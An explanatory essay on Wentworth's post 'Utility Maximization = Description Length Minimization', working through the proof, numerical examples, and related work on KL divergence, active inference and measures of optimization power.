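# Wentworth's "Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization"

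## What does the post claim, and how does the proof go?

*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* is a short essay by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, posted on 18 February 2021 to two online forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. It connects decision theory with information theory. The standard rule in decision theory is to choose the act with the highest expected utility when the outcome is uncertain. Information theory studies how many binary digits, or bits, it takes to record or send a message. Wentworth argues that following the standard rule is equivalent to choosing the act that minimizes the average number of bits needed to describe the resulting world in a fixed code.

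The essay belongs to the sequence *Basic Foundations for Agent Models*, which works towards a "selection theorem", a result that describes which kind of agent a selection process such as evolution or training will favour. The equivalence does not depend on that project, and proving it takes a few lines of algebra once the terms are defined.

### From many states to few

Wentworth began with an informal picture of optimization, in which a process pushes the world into a small set of states from any of a large number of starting points. He credited two earlier writers with formal versions of it. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), an observer ranks all possible outcomes by preference and works out what share are at least as good as the one the process reached. A smaller share means a smaller target and stronger optimization. Alex Flint, in *The ground of optimization*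 (2020), used the example of building a house. Lumber can lie around a building site in many ways, and nearly all of them lead to the same finished house, so the house still gets built if someone moves all the lumber ten feet to the left.

Wentworth also described the building site in terms of a code. Suppose a probability model assigns a high probability to there being a house on the site. An efficient code for that model uses short strings for states with a house and longer strings for states with loose lumber, so the builders shorten the site's description by building the house. Wentworth told readers that if this seemed trivial, they had probably understood it.

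### Expected utility

The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities given the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry but encumbered has utility 5, getting wet has utility 0, and walking dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it at home has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

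The choice depends on more than the order of the utilities. Changing them to 4, 2 and 8 keeps the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella at home now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4. The walker can change the unit and the zero point without affecting the choice. Multiplying the original utilities by 3 and adding 7, for example, makes the two expected utilities 22 and 19, so taking the umbrella is still better, as it would be with any other positive multiplier and any other added constant.

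This freedom comes from the way theorists construct utility scales. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least. She is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. That puts Bangkok three quarters of the way up her scale. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, Bangkok gets 3/4, and if it runs from 1 to 5, Bangkok gets 4. Both scales describe the same preferences, and Wentworth's proof uses this freedom to choose between them.

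### Code length, entropy and cross-entropy

A code saves bits by using short strings for common messages. Morse code, for example, has one symbol for the letter e and four for q. If half of all days are sunny, a quarter rainy, an eighth snowy and an eighth foggy, a weather station can report them as 0, 10, 110 and 111 respectively. The average report is then 1.75 bits long, and no code does better for these frequencies.

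The right length for each string follows from the probability of what it stands for. An optimal code for a model M describes the state x in

−log2 P[x|M] bits,

where P[x|M] is the probability that M gives to x. A probability of 1/2 means one bit and a probability of 1/8 means three. (Wentworth's text leaves out the minus sign in one sentence. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the formula needs it.) Many probabilities give fractional lengths, such as 0.807 bits. No single string has that length, but there are methods that encode many states together, and with them the rounding error per state shrinks towards nothing.

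Entropy is the smallest average number of bits needed to describe draws from a distribution, here 1.75. Suppose the station moves to a place where all four kinds of weather are equally common, but the staff keep the old code. The average report grows to (1 + 2 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.25 bits, although a code suited to the new climate would need only 2. The 2.25 bits is a cross-entropy, the average code length when the states come from one distribution and the code is optimal for another. The extra 0.25 bits is the KL divergence between the two distributions.

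Wentworth deliberately keeps the "wrong" code and deals with the surplus by changing the weather, whereas an engineer would normally change the code.

### The definition of an optimizer

The formal statement has four parts:

- X, the world state: the variables that describe the part of the world under optimization.
- θ, the choice, or more generally whatever parameters the optimization adjusts.
- M1(θ), a probability model of how X turns out, given θ.
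- M2, the target model: a fixed probability model that defines the code and plays the part of the utility function.

An optimizer takes in one value θ and returns another, θ′, such that

E[−log2 P[X|M2] | M1(θ′)] ≤ E[−log2 P[X|M2] | M1(θ)],

with equality only if θ already achieves the smallest possible value. Each side is an expected code length: draw states from M1, describe them in the code for M2, and take the average. In words, the new choice leads to a world that takes fewer bits to describe than the old choice did, unless no choice could improve on the old one.

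Wentworth wanted the inequality to hold for many different starting values of θ, which corresponds to Flint's example of lumber that someone has moved. The definition covers a single step, but an iterative process can feed θ′ back in as the next starting value. The definition does not require a separate thing that does the optimizing. In a physical system, θ may change over time, and the system qualifies if its successive values satisfy the inequality. A marble sinking through honey would qualify, given an M2 with shorter codes for lower positions. The equality clause is stricter than it looks. A search procedure that gets stuck on a middling solution returns its starting value even though better values exist, so by the letter of the definition it is not an optimizer from that starting point.

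The definition doesn't specify what it means to suppose that someone chooses θ, and decision theorists disagree about this. Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence, so M1(θ) is a base model M conditioned on the choice being θ. Causal decision theory treats the choice as an intervention, so M1(θ) comes from setting θ directly in M, cutting the influences that would normally determine it, and working out the effects.

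In most situations the two methods give the same probabilities. They differ in Newcomb's problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. The player can take a closed box alone or take it along with an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if she expected the player to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Let X be the player's winnings and let M2 have shorter codes for larger sums. Conditioning on the choice of one box makes the million likely, so one-boxing has the shorter expected code length. Intervening on the choice doesn't change what is in the closed box, and taking both boxes always adds $1,000, so two-boxing has the shorter expected code length. Both calculations use the same code and inequality. Wentworth's definition works with either theory and gives no reason to prefer one.

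### The proof in both directions

Going from a target model to a utility function is immediate. Take any M2 and define

u(x) = log2 P[x|M2].

Expected code length now equals negative expected utility, so minimizing one maximizes the other. The only caveat is that M2 should give every state nonzero probability, because a state with zero probability would have infinite code length and a utility of minus infinity.

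The other direction starts from a utility function u and looks for a suitable M2. Reading u directly as a log probability usually fails, because the numbers 2^u need not sum to 1. With three states of utility 2, 1 and 0, for instance, they sum to 7. This is where the slack in the utility scale comes in. Replace u with αu + β, where α is positive, and require that

αu(x) + β = log2 P[x|M2].

Raising 2 to the power of each side gives P[x|M2] = 2^β · 2^(αu(x)). Powers of two are positive, so no probability can come out negative. To make the probabilities sum to 1, add up 2^(αu(x)) over all the states, call the total Z, and set β = −log2 Z. The result is

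P[x|M2] = 2^(αu(x)) / Z.

The code length of x is therefore log2 Z − αu(x). Averaging over states drawn from M1(θ) gives the equation that contains the whole result:

expected code length = log2 Z − α × expected utility.

Z is the same for every θ and α is positive, so one choice has a higher expected utility than another if and only if it has a shorter expected code length. Maximizing expected utility and minimizing expected code length therefore give the same ranking of all choices, as well as the same best choice. This holds however M1(θ) came about, since the proof only takes an average over it.

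Wentworth used natural logarithms instead of base 2 in this step, which only multiplies α by a constant. Any positive α works, so each utility function has a family of target models. These models assign different numbers of bits to the same state, but all lead to the same choices.

The argument assumes a finite world, a condition that the post does not state and that Leon Lang pointed out in a later review. With finitely many states and finite utilities, Z is finite. With infinitely many states, the sum may or may not converge. Suppose utility falls by 1 for every broken window in a city, with no upper limit on windows. With α = 1, Z is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, which comes to 2, and a city with n broken windows has a code length of n + 1 bits, so the proof still works. If utility instead rises by 1 for every paperclip, also without limit, Z is infinite and M2 is not a probability distribution,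 so that case needs separate treatment.

The link between utility and log probability is older than the post. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun's *A conversion between utility and information* (2009) derives reward as a constant times the logarithm of probability. Their *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) proves that the conversion must be logarithmic if only differences in utility matter, these differences add up, and a decision-maker gives more probability to events with more utility. Wentworth doesn't need these axioms because code lengths are already logarithms. Ortega and Braun also write α for their conversion factor, but theirs multiplies the logarithm while Wentworth's multiplies the utility, so one is the reciprocal of the other.

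### A worked example

Suppose the building site has three possible final states, with utility 2 for a finished house, 1 for a bare frame and 0 for a pile of lumber. With α = 1, Z = 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, and the target model and its code are as follows.

| Final state | Utility | 2^utility | Probability under M2 | Code length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 2 | 4 | 4/7 | 0.807 |
| Frame | 1 | 2 | 2/7 | 1.807 |
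| Lumber | 0 | 1 | 1/7 | 2.807 |

Each extra unit of utility shortens the description by one bit. Now suppose the builder has two plans. Plan A ends with a house half the time and a frame half the time. Plan B ends with a house 70% of the time and only lumber the other 30%.

Plan A has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 and an expected code length of 0.5 × 0.807 + 0.5 × 1.807 = 1.307 bits. Plan B has an expected utility of 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.4 and an expected code length of 0.7 × 0.807 + 0.3 × 2.807 = 1.407 bits. Plan A's expected utility is 0.1 higher, and its expected code length is 0.1 bits shorter. The two quantities add up to log2 7, or about 2.807, for any plan.

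The probabilities in the table only define the code. The forecasts come from the plans, so nobody has to believe that the site has a 4/7 chance of ending up with a house.

### What "compressible" means

Wentworth described optimizing a system as making it compressible by a particular model, which can sound like making it simple or uniform. A commenter called tailcalled raised an apparent counterexample. An engineer removes the redundancy from a badly written algorithm that was slowing a server, and a wide range of other useful tasks immediately use the freed capacity. The server has improved, but its memory now holds a more varied mixture of data and would seem to need a longer description.

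Wentworth replied that we should compress the target of the optimization, not the whole system. In this case X would probably be the program's running time, with its output held constant, or perhaps the running times of many programs on the machine. If the code gives shorter strings to shorter running times, the engineer's work shortens the description of X, which doesn't include the contents of memory.

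tailcalled had already seen that if X is the contents of memory, M2 can still assign extra long codes to undesirable states, even when those states are simpler and more homogeneous than the good ones. He suspected that this might lead to improper probability distributions, whose total is infinite. This is only a minor concern for a real server, because its memory has a finite number of possible states and Z is therefore finite.

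Another commenter, Sonata Green, asked about a wall with as many cubbyholes as possible, where each added hole makes the wall more complex. Wentworth's advice was to give smooth walls very long codes. For example, a small wall might have ten places, each with or without a hole. If utility is the number of holes and α = 1, then Z is 3^10, or 59,049, and a wall with k holes has a code length of 15.85 − k bits. The blank wall has the longest code of all 1,024 possible walls, even though it is easy to describe in words. The code for a wall with five irregularly placed holes is 5 bits shorter. "Short" always means short in the code for M2, and that code can give shorter descriptions to cluttered walls as easily as to orderly ones.

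### Whose models are M1 and M2?

The construction contains two models of the world, and a reader may mistake one of them, M2, for the optimizer's own beliefs about the world. Jeffrey Ladish did this in the comments when he restated the orthogonality thesis, the view that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, as the view that any level of intelligence can go with any model of the world M2. This clashed with his intuition that advanced intelligences would converge on a shared model of the world even if they had different goals.

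Wentworth answered that neither model belongs to the optimizer. M1 is an observer's model, or a "God's-eye view", and M2 describes what the world is being optimized toward. Two agents could therefore share every factual belief and still have different M2s, which removes the clash that troubled Ladish.

Expected utility theory allows this use of M1. Theorists often take the probabilities in it to be the agent's degrees of belief, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the formalism doesn't require this interpretation and that objective chances would also work. The choice of probabilities matters when the agent is wrong. Suppose the builder starts with plan A but comes to believe that plan B has a 90% chance of producing a house. By her probabilities, plan B has an expected utility of 1.8 and an expected code length of 1.007 bits, so she switches. For an observer who knows that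 the chance is 70%, the switch raises the expected code length from 1.307 to 1.407 bits. The builder has maximized expected utility according to her own beliefs, but her switch fails the test for an optimizer under the observer's M1. The algebra holds for either set of probabilities, as long as the same set is used to calculate both expected utility and expected code length.

In the same reply, Wentworth described where an optimizer's own beliefs would enter. He considered a subsystem of the world that determines θ′ and has to reduce expected code length across a range of environments. He conjectured that it can reduce code length only so far if θ′ is the same in every environment. For example, a builder who follows one fixed sequence of movements will do badly on a site where the lumber is somewhere else. To get past the limit, the subsystem has to make θ′ depend on the environment, which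 Wentworth took to be the basic purpose of knowledge for an optimizer. He thought this internal model, which is separate from both M1 and M2, was likely to converge between agents with different goals.

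## Does maximizing utility mean making the world match a model?

A utility function only ranks outcomes and gambles over them. M2 has more content because it describes a possible world. Wentworth therefore proposed that an agent that maximizes expected utility is trying to make the world resemble M2. This interpretation is correct when the optimizer cannot change how unpredictable the world is. Otherwise it usually fails, because an optimizer with a free choice brings about the single best state and ignores the rest of the model.

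### Entropy plus divergence

Write p1(x) for the probability of state x under M1(θ) and p2(x) for its probability under M2. For every state,

−log2 p2(x) = −log2 p1(x) + log2 [p1(x) / p2(x)].

Averaging each term over states drawn from M1 gives

expected code length = entropy of M1 + D_KL(M1||M2).

Neither term can be negative. The KL divergence, which is the average number of extra bits needed when using the code for M2, is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

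Wentworth's post has the two models in the opposite order in the last term, as Leon Lang noticed in his review, but the sum is correct only with M1 first. For a plan that is certain to produce a house, D_KL(M1||M2) is 0.807 bits. The reversed divergence is infinite, because a bare frame has some probability under M2 and none under the plan.

An optimizer can thus shorten the description of X by making X more predictable or by bringing its distribution, M1, closer to M2. If the entropy is fixed, only the second method is left, so maximizing expected utility is the same as bringing M1 as close as possible to M2. Suppose each of the builder's plans ends in one of two final states with equal probability, and so has an entropy of 1 bit. The KL divergence from M2 is 0.307 bits for the plan that ends in a house or a frame, 0.807 for house or lumber, and 1.307 for frame or lumber. The plans' expected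 utilities are 1.5, 1 and 0.5, so the plan closest to M2 is also the best.

Wentworth gave thermodynamics as a setting where entropy cannot be reduced, but the second law applies to an isolated system as a whole, and X is usually a small part of the world. A builder can make the final state of a site much more predictable while the entropy of the surroundings rises.

### The best state and the best match

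The next table compares four plans for the building site, with α = 1 as before. The plan that copies M2 produces a house with probability 4/7, a frame with probability 2/7 and lumber with probability 1/7.

| Plan | Expected utility | Entropy | KL divergence | Expected code length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A certain house | 2 | 0 | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| Plan A | 1.5 | 1 | 0.307 | 1.307 |
| A copy of M2 | 1.43 | 1.379 | 0 | 1.379 |
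| Plan B | 1.4 | 0.881 | 0.526 | 1.407 |

The certain house has the highest expected utility and the shortest code, but it is the furthest of the four from M2. The house that matches M2 perfectly ranks third on both utility and code length. An average of code lengths cannot be lower than the shortest of them, so an optimizer that can bring about any distribution will put all the probability on the state with the highest utility.

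An anonymous commenter made this point under the post, arguing that an optimizer with full control over the distribution of X would choose one with zero entropy, so "it's all about the entropy term". The commenter contrasted this with the bias-variance trade-off in statistics, where the best result balances two kinds of error. Wentworth replied that the KL divergence still determines which state the optimizer chooses, and agreed that he had not intended a trade-off. His reply is correct. Entropy is zero whether a house, a frame or lumber is certain, but the KL divergences are 0.807, 1.807 and 2.807 bits respectively, so the optimizer chooses the house. But when an outcome is certain, the KL divergence equals that outcome's code length, so the reply doesn't show that the optimizer is making the world match a model.

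A further difficulty is that the builder's preferences don't determine which model the world is supposed to resemble. Changing the scale factor α changes M2 and can change which plan is closest to it, but doesn't affect her choices as long as she minimizes expected code length. At α = 1, plan A is closer than the certain house. At α = 3, M2 gives the house a probability of 64/73, or about 88%, and the certain house is closer, at 0.190 bits to plan A's 0.690.

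### The coin and the die

Wentworth offers a way to apply his reading even where entropy varies. Suppose someone can flip a coin or roll a die to determine a result. We can redescribe the situation so that both the flip and the roll always happen and X includes both outcomes. The choice then only determines which outcome the result copies. The entropy of X is the same either way, and the new target model gives all values of the added variables equal probability, so these variables don't affect the choice.

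Suppose a roll of a fair six-sided die has utility 1 if the result is 1 or 2, and utility 0 otherwise. With α = 1, Z is 8, and the code lengths are 2 bits for a result of 1 or 2 and 3 bits for the others.

| | Coin | Die |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1 | 0.333 |
| Expected code length of the result | 2 | 2.667 |
| Entropy of the result | 1 | 2.585 |
| KL divergence, result only | 1 | 0.082 |
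| KL divergence, both throws included | 2 | 2.667 |

The coin has the higher expected utility, but the die is closer to the target before the change. After the change, the coin is closer, as Wentworth's argument requires.

The last row is identical to the row of expected code lengths. The two throws have 12 equally likely combinations, so the new X has an entropy of log2 12, or 3.585 bits. The result adds no entropy because the throws and the choice determine it. Encoding the throws under the new target model also takes 3.585 bits, which lengthens every code by that amount. Subtracting the entropy from the new code length therefore leaves the old code length. The construction is valid, but the divergence to be minimized equals the original objective.

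It also prevents an exact match. Under the new target model, the result is independent of the throws, but in the world it always equals one of them. The new divergence still includes the entropy of the result, which seemed to have dropped out, as a measure of this dependence. The divergence could reach zero only if the old expected code length were zero, which would require M2 to give one result a probability of 1.

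Edouard Harris wrote out a formal version in the comments, and Wentworth confirmed it. Harris adds an extra variable that is independent of the original under both models. He leaves the distribution of the original variable unchanged and makes the target model uniform over the extra one. The entropies of independent variables add, so the extra variable has to become less random whenever the original becomes more random. In the example, the extra variable can be whichever throw the result doesn't use. The new divergence then differs from the old expected code length by a constant, so the ranking of choices stays the same. The conclusion about matching also stays the same. If one of the options guarantees a house, no plan can have a new divergence below 0.807 bits.

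### Ortega and Braun's earlier results

Ortega and Braun published much of this mathematics more than a decade before Wentworth. *A conversion between utility and information* uses the same conversion of an arbitrary score into a log probability, with the same normalizing constant, and splits an agent's expected reward into entropies and a KL divergence. In one example, an agent predicts a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and updates its estimate after each toss. The divergence between the coin and the agent's expectations falls towards zero, leaving the coin's entropy of about 0.47 bits per toss. This agent reduces the divergence by changing its model, whereas Wentworth's optimizer has to change the world because its M2 is fixed.

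In *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, Ortega and Braun (2010) derived their logarithmic rule, U = α log P + β, from similar axioms. P describes how the system itself tends to behave, and the theorist infers its preferences from that behavior. Wentworth's M2, by contrast, doesn't have to resemble anything that happens.

Ortega and Braun then proved that P maximizes free utility, their name for expected utility plus α times entropy. With α = 1, the building plan that copies M2 has a free utility of 1.43 + 1.379, or about 2.81, while the certain house has only 2. For every plan in the first table, free utility and KL divergence add up to log2 7, so maximizing free utility minimizes KL divergence. The α acts as a temperature. As it approaches zero, the optimal distribution concentrates on the best state, and as it grows, the distribution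 becomes uniform.

They rewarded entropy because finding the best action takes resources. In their model, a decision-maker starts from an initial distribution over outcomes and loses α units of utility for each bit of KL divergence from it. If the initial distribution is uniform, this penalty is the same as a reward for entropy, apart from a constant. Matching a model is therefore the right policy for a decision-maker who is penalized for precision, but standard expected utility theory has no such penalty.

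### Two objectives for an agent

Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) gave the two aims separate names in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*. An agent with an evidence objective maximizes the expected log probability of its observations under a "desire distribution". This is Wentworth's objective when M2 is the desire distribution. An agent with a divergence objective minimizes the KL divergence from its predicted observations to the desire distribution. The two objectives coincide when the desire distribution has one very sharp peak.

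In a numerical test, Millidge and colleagues used a desire distribution made of two bell curves, centred on 1 and 4, and adjusted the means and variances of a predicted distribution of the same form. The prediction collapsed into an extremely narrow spike at the desire distribution's highest point under the evidence objective, but reproduced both curves almost perfectly under the divergence objective.

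Millidge and colleagues also offered the divergence objective as an explanation of probability matching, which psychologists observe in choice experiments. When one option is rewarded 90% of the time and another 10%, people often choose the worse option about 10% of the time. They then succeed 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of the time, when always choosing the better option would give them 90%. A chooser who matches a target of 90% and 10% behaves the same way. They suggested that in changing environments, the extra exploration might make up for the lost reward.

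In *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020), Hafner, Ortega and colleagues built a framework for agents on the divergence objective. Minimizing KL divergence rewards entropy as well as probability under the target, and they welcomed this as a built-in form of exploration that leads an agent to seek out rare inputs. They summarized the objective as "optimize a function but don't be too confident". Expected utility maximization is the limiting case in which the target is so sharp that it outweighs the entropy, as began to happen with the builder at α = 3. They also acknowledged that the framework can describe any system that has settled into a stable distribution, because one can always take that distribution as the target. Saying that a system makes the world match a model is therefore informative only if something limits the choice of model.

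### Active inference

Wentworth guessed that the neuroscientist Karl Friston had probably said all this already. Friston developed active inference, a theory in which perception and action both serve to bring an organism's predictions and its sensations into line. Agents in the theory choose plans that minimize expected free energy. Kenny (2025), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, gives the standard definition, which in the terms used here is

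expected free energy = expected code length of observations − expected information gain.

The code is optimal for a distribution of preferred observations. The information gain is how much the agent expects its observations to reduce its uncertainty about the hidden state of the world.

Matt MacDermott pointed out in a comment on the post that the code-length term, which Friston calls extrinsic value, is exactly Wentworth's objective. He added that Friston often constructs the preferred distribution by exponentiating a utility function and normalizing it, as Wentworth does. Two active inference papers support MacDermott's point. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) notes that removing the information term from expected free energy leaves expected utility. *Active Inference with People* (2026), which applies the theory to the design of experiments, treats the code-length term as an expected utility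 whose reward is the log of the preferred probability.

The information term can change decisions. Suppose plan B would also give the builder half a bit of information about the quality of her timber. Its expected free energy is then 1.407 − 0.5 = 0.907, which is lower than plan A's 1.307, so she chooses plan B even if she will never use the information. An expected utility maximizer values information only for the better choices it makes possible, unless its utility function includes knowledge.

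If the agent can observe the state of the world directly, the information gain equals the entropy of the predicted states. Expected free energy is then D_KL(M1||M2), which is how Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) define it for this case in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) describes this divergence as the contrast between how things are and how they should be for the agent. An active-inference builder with α = 1 would therefore prefer the copy of M2 to building one house with certainty. Da Costa and colleagues proved that such agents maximize expected reward as α goes to infinity, and that they break ties in favour of the plan with the highest entropy. Even in this limit, the standard planning method is optimal only one step ahead. A recursive version, in which the agent takes its own later choices into account,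 is optimal over any finite number of steps.

Hafner and colleagues wrote instead that an active-inference agent with nothing left to learn settles on the most probable input under its model, whereas their own agent would sample from the whole distribution. Friston is a co-author of both papers. The conflict comes from the definition of expected free energy, which, as Kenny notes, the underlying theory doesn't fix. Kenny calculated expected free energy without the usual approximations and got a KL divergence over states plus the entropy of future observations. When the agent observes states directly, that sum is Wentworth's expected code length. Kenny prefers to minimize only the divergence. So an active-inference agent is a maximizer if its designer includes the entropy term and a matcher otherwise.

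### The dark room

Lang wondered whether an agent could combine modelling the world and improving it into a single task. It would start with the false prediction that the world is already as it should be, then act to make the prediction true. He asked whether theorists of predictive processing had this in mind, and raised a familiar puzzle about their view: if people only want to predict their surroundings well, why don't they sit in a dark room where nothing happens? He suggested, though he wasn't sure he believed it, that people start by predicting a desirable world and are too weak as predictors to correct that prediction except by acting.

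With a fixed M2, the dark room puzzle has a simpler answer. Suppose M2 gives the dark room a probability of 1/1024 and each of 16 events in an ordinary day a probability of 1/32. The room is perfectly predictable, so it has no entropy, but its code length is 10 bits, all from divergence. A day in which one of the 16 events happens at random takes 5 bits, 4 from entropy and 1 from divergence. The ordinary day has the shorter code because M2 describes a preferred world, so the explanation doesn't depend on any weakness in prediction.

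The answer depends on keeping M2 fixed. If the agent revised M2 to fit its experience, staying in the room long enough would give the room a short description under M2. In most active-inference models, the designer avoids this by specifying the preferences in advance, since the agents generally cannot learn what they should do, according to *Prior preferences in active inference agents*. Hafner and colleagues, whose agents can use a learned model as the target, warned that minimizing surprise can have trivial solutions and relied on the rewards for entropy and information gain to prevent them.

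### The Jeffrey-Bolker rotation

Adele Lopez thought the post also gave an intuitive explanation of the Jeffrey-Bolker rotation, a way of interpreting beliefs as utilities and vice versa. In the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, an agent's preferences don't determine its probabilities and utilities separately. We can plot each event as a point, with its probability on one axis and its probability multiplied by its utility (nicknamed "shouldness") on the other. Rotating all the points by the same angle changes both coordinates but preserves the order of preference, as long as every probability stays positive.

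Alex Mennen replied that he didn't see the connection. Shouldness multiplies the agent's own probabilities by utility, while Wentworth turns utility into a probability distribution without using any beliefs. In the building site example, a house with utility 2 has a shouldness of 0.2 if the agent thinks its probability is 10%, and 1.8 if she thinks it is 90%. M2 gives the house 4/7 in both cases. Lopez's comparison holds only in the loose sense that both express utility in the form of a probability. The rotation also turns part of the agent's beliefs into utilities, but Wentworth's proof has no such step, since M1 stays the same throughout.

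## Do the bits measure how much optimization has taken place?

Wentworth's construction gives each choice an expected code length in bits. These lengths rank choices correctly, but a fall in code length doesn't by itself measure how much optimization has taken place, because its size depends on the scale factor α, which the optimizer's preferences don't determine.

### An easy target

A commenter called localdeity objected to the title of Wentworth's post. Suppose the world has 2^100 possible states, so that 100 bits are enough to describe any of them. Someone assigns utility 0 to 2^98 of these states, chosen at random, and utility 1 to all the others. An optimizer can fully satisfy her by bringing about any of the 3 × 2^98 states she likes. Specifying one of those still takes 99.58 bits, so giving her everything she wants shortens the description by less than half a bit.

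Wentworth replied that this was "a feature, not a bug". Someone who likes three quarters of all possible worlds is easy to please, so satisfying her should count as little optimization. Satisfying her is also unlikely to leave other agents much worse off, which matters when they make deals with her. He added that a change in utility is large or small only relative to other changes in the same utility function, whereas compression gives changes a meaningful size.

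That is true of the number of states, but not of expected code length. If every state is equally likely at the start, expected utility rises from 0.75 to 1 when a liked state becomes certain. Expected code length then falls by 0.25α bits, by the equation in the proof.

| α | Code length, liked state | Code length, disliked state | Expected code length at the start | Fall in expected code length | Shrinkage of the state space |
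|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.976 | 100.076 | 100.001 | 0.025 | 0.415 |
| 1 | 99.807 | 100.807 | 100.057 | 0.25 | 0.415 |
| 10 | 99.585 | 109.585 | 102.085 | 2.5 | 0.415 |

All three codes represent the same preferences and lead to the same choices. The last two columns would agree if α were about 1.66, but there is no reason to prefer that value. Wentworth acknowledges that α can be chosen freely but doesn't discuss how the choice affects the bit count.

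localdeity then changed the example so that the sizes of utility differences mattered. Half of the liked states now have utility 1 and the other half have utility 2, while the disliked states have utility 0, −100 or something far lower. These are different preferences, because the gap between 1 and 2 serves as a unit. Moving from a uniform start to a random liked state raises expected utility by 0.375 if the disliked states have utility 0, and by 25.375 if they have utility −100. Expected code length falls by α times those amounts. The state space shrinks by 0.415 bits either way, since that figure depends only on how many states the person dislikes.

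### Extra bits are extra utility

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (Matt MacDermott and a co-author, 2023) looks for a standard unit of optimization, like the one Claude Shannon found for information. They point out that, with α = 1, changing from one objective to the other only adds a constant to the utility function. The equivalence preserves the sizes of the differences between acts as well as their order, and they call it as strong as it could be. For the same reason, they conclude that it is not a useful way to measure optimization. The extra bits that one act achieves over another are just extra units of expected utility.

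In the building example, plan A beats plan B by 0.1 bits when the house, frame and lumber have utilities of 2, 1 and 0. If the builder multiplies these utilities by 10 and α stays at 1, plan A wins by 1 bit, even though neither the plans nor her preferences have changed.

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested that the scale might have a meaning for real systems. Such systems may choose each option with a probability that grows exponentially with its utility, instead of always taking the best one. A larger scale then makes mistakes rarer, so an observer could estimate the scale from the system's behavior. An ideal expected utility maximizer never makes such mistakes, so its scale couldn't be estimated this way.

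### Counting the outcomes that are at least as good

Yudkowsky's measure avoids the problem because it only uses the order of the outcomes. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, he converted the share of equally good or better states to bits:

optimization power of x = −log2 (share of states at least as good as x).

Reaching the second-best of eight states scores −log2(2/8), or 2 bits. In localdeity's first example, every liked state scores 0.415 bits, no matter how we scale the utilities.

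If the states are not equally likely to begin with, we can replace the share of states with a probability. MacDermott and his co-author used a default distribution, which describes what would happen without the optimizer. An outcome's score is then −log2 of the default probability of doing at least as well. An act with an uncertain outcome gets the average score of its possible outcomes.

This measure can disagree with expected utility. If a house, a frame and lumber are equally likely by default, they score 1.585, 0.585 and 0 bits. Plan B scores more bits on average than plan A (1.109 versus 1.085) but has lower expected utility. The frame gets 0.585 bits whether it is almost as good as the house or barely better than the lumber. MacDermott and his co-author thought it should get more in the first case.

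They tried weighting the outcomes by utility. Their revised score is based on the share of the default expected utility, measured from the worst outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. In the example, the house accounts for two thirds of that utility and scores 0.585 bits. But the score depends on the worst outcome even if that outcome cannot happen. If we add a meteor strike with utility −1,000 and probability zero, the house accounts for 1,002/3,003 of the total and scores 1.584 bits.

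MacDermott and his co-author wrote that adding an impossible bad outcome could make the score arbitrarily low. Under their formula, it instead moves the score towards Yudkowsky's, which is 1.585 bits for the house. Their objection still holds, because an impossible outcome should not affect the score.

### Six conditions

The same two writers published a sequel, *Optimisation Measures*, in August 2023. It lists six formal conditions for a score that depends on the default distribution, the distribution an act produces, and the utility function:

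1. Continuity: the score varies continuously with the probabilities and utilities.
2. Invariance under positive scaling: multiplying all utilities by a positive number leaves the score unchanged.
3. Invariance under translation: adding a constant to all utilities leaves the score unchanged.
4. Zero for unchanged expected utility: an act scores zero if its expected utility equals the default.
5. Strict monotonicity: an act with higher expected utility gets a higher score.
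6. Convex-linearity: a lottery between two acts scores the average of their scores, weighted by the lottery's probabilities.

A score meets all six only if it has the form

a × (expected utility of the act − expected utility by default),

where the positive number a may depend on the default distribution and the utility function. By the sixth condition, the score must be an average of scores for single outcomes. By the fifth, those single-outcome scores must rank every lottery as the utility function does, so they must be the same utility function on another scale. The fourth fixes the zero point. To satisfy the second, a must shrink when the utilities grow.

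This formula also gives the decrease in Wentworth's expected code length when α equals a. His bits satisfy every condition except the second if α is constant, and they satisfy all six if a suitable rule sets α for each utility function. So the six conditions, like his proof, don't determine how to choose α.

One possible rule is to divide by the utility gap between two fixed outcomes. If those are the house and the lumber, and all three final states are equally likely by default, plan A scores (1.5 − 1)/2, or 0.25, in any units of utility. But this is only expected utility expressed relative to a chosen gap. The sequel has a seventh, informal condition that a measure should be "interesting and not weird", which rules out merely restating expected utility. MacDermott and his co-author regarded their theorem as moderately strong evidence, though not proof, that no measure could meet all seven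 conditions. A subtler rule for choosing *a* might still be interesting.

A commenter questioned the fourth and fifth conditions, asking why getting away with an armed robbery should count as less optimization than working a menial job if the person wants to maximize her income and the job pays more. One reply was that we may want to give credit only for useful optimization, so a difficult achievement that brings the person little of what she wants would earn little credit.

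### The least disturbance

Scott Garrabrant suggested a measure that drops the sixth condition. It starts with how much an act disturbs the world, regardless of anyone's goals. The amount of optimization is the smallest disturbance that would achieve at least as much expected utility as the act did. Any extra disturbance from rearranging things to no purpose therefore doesn't count.

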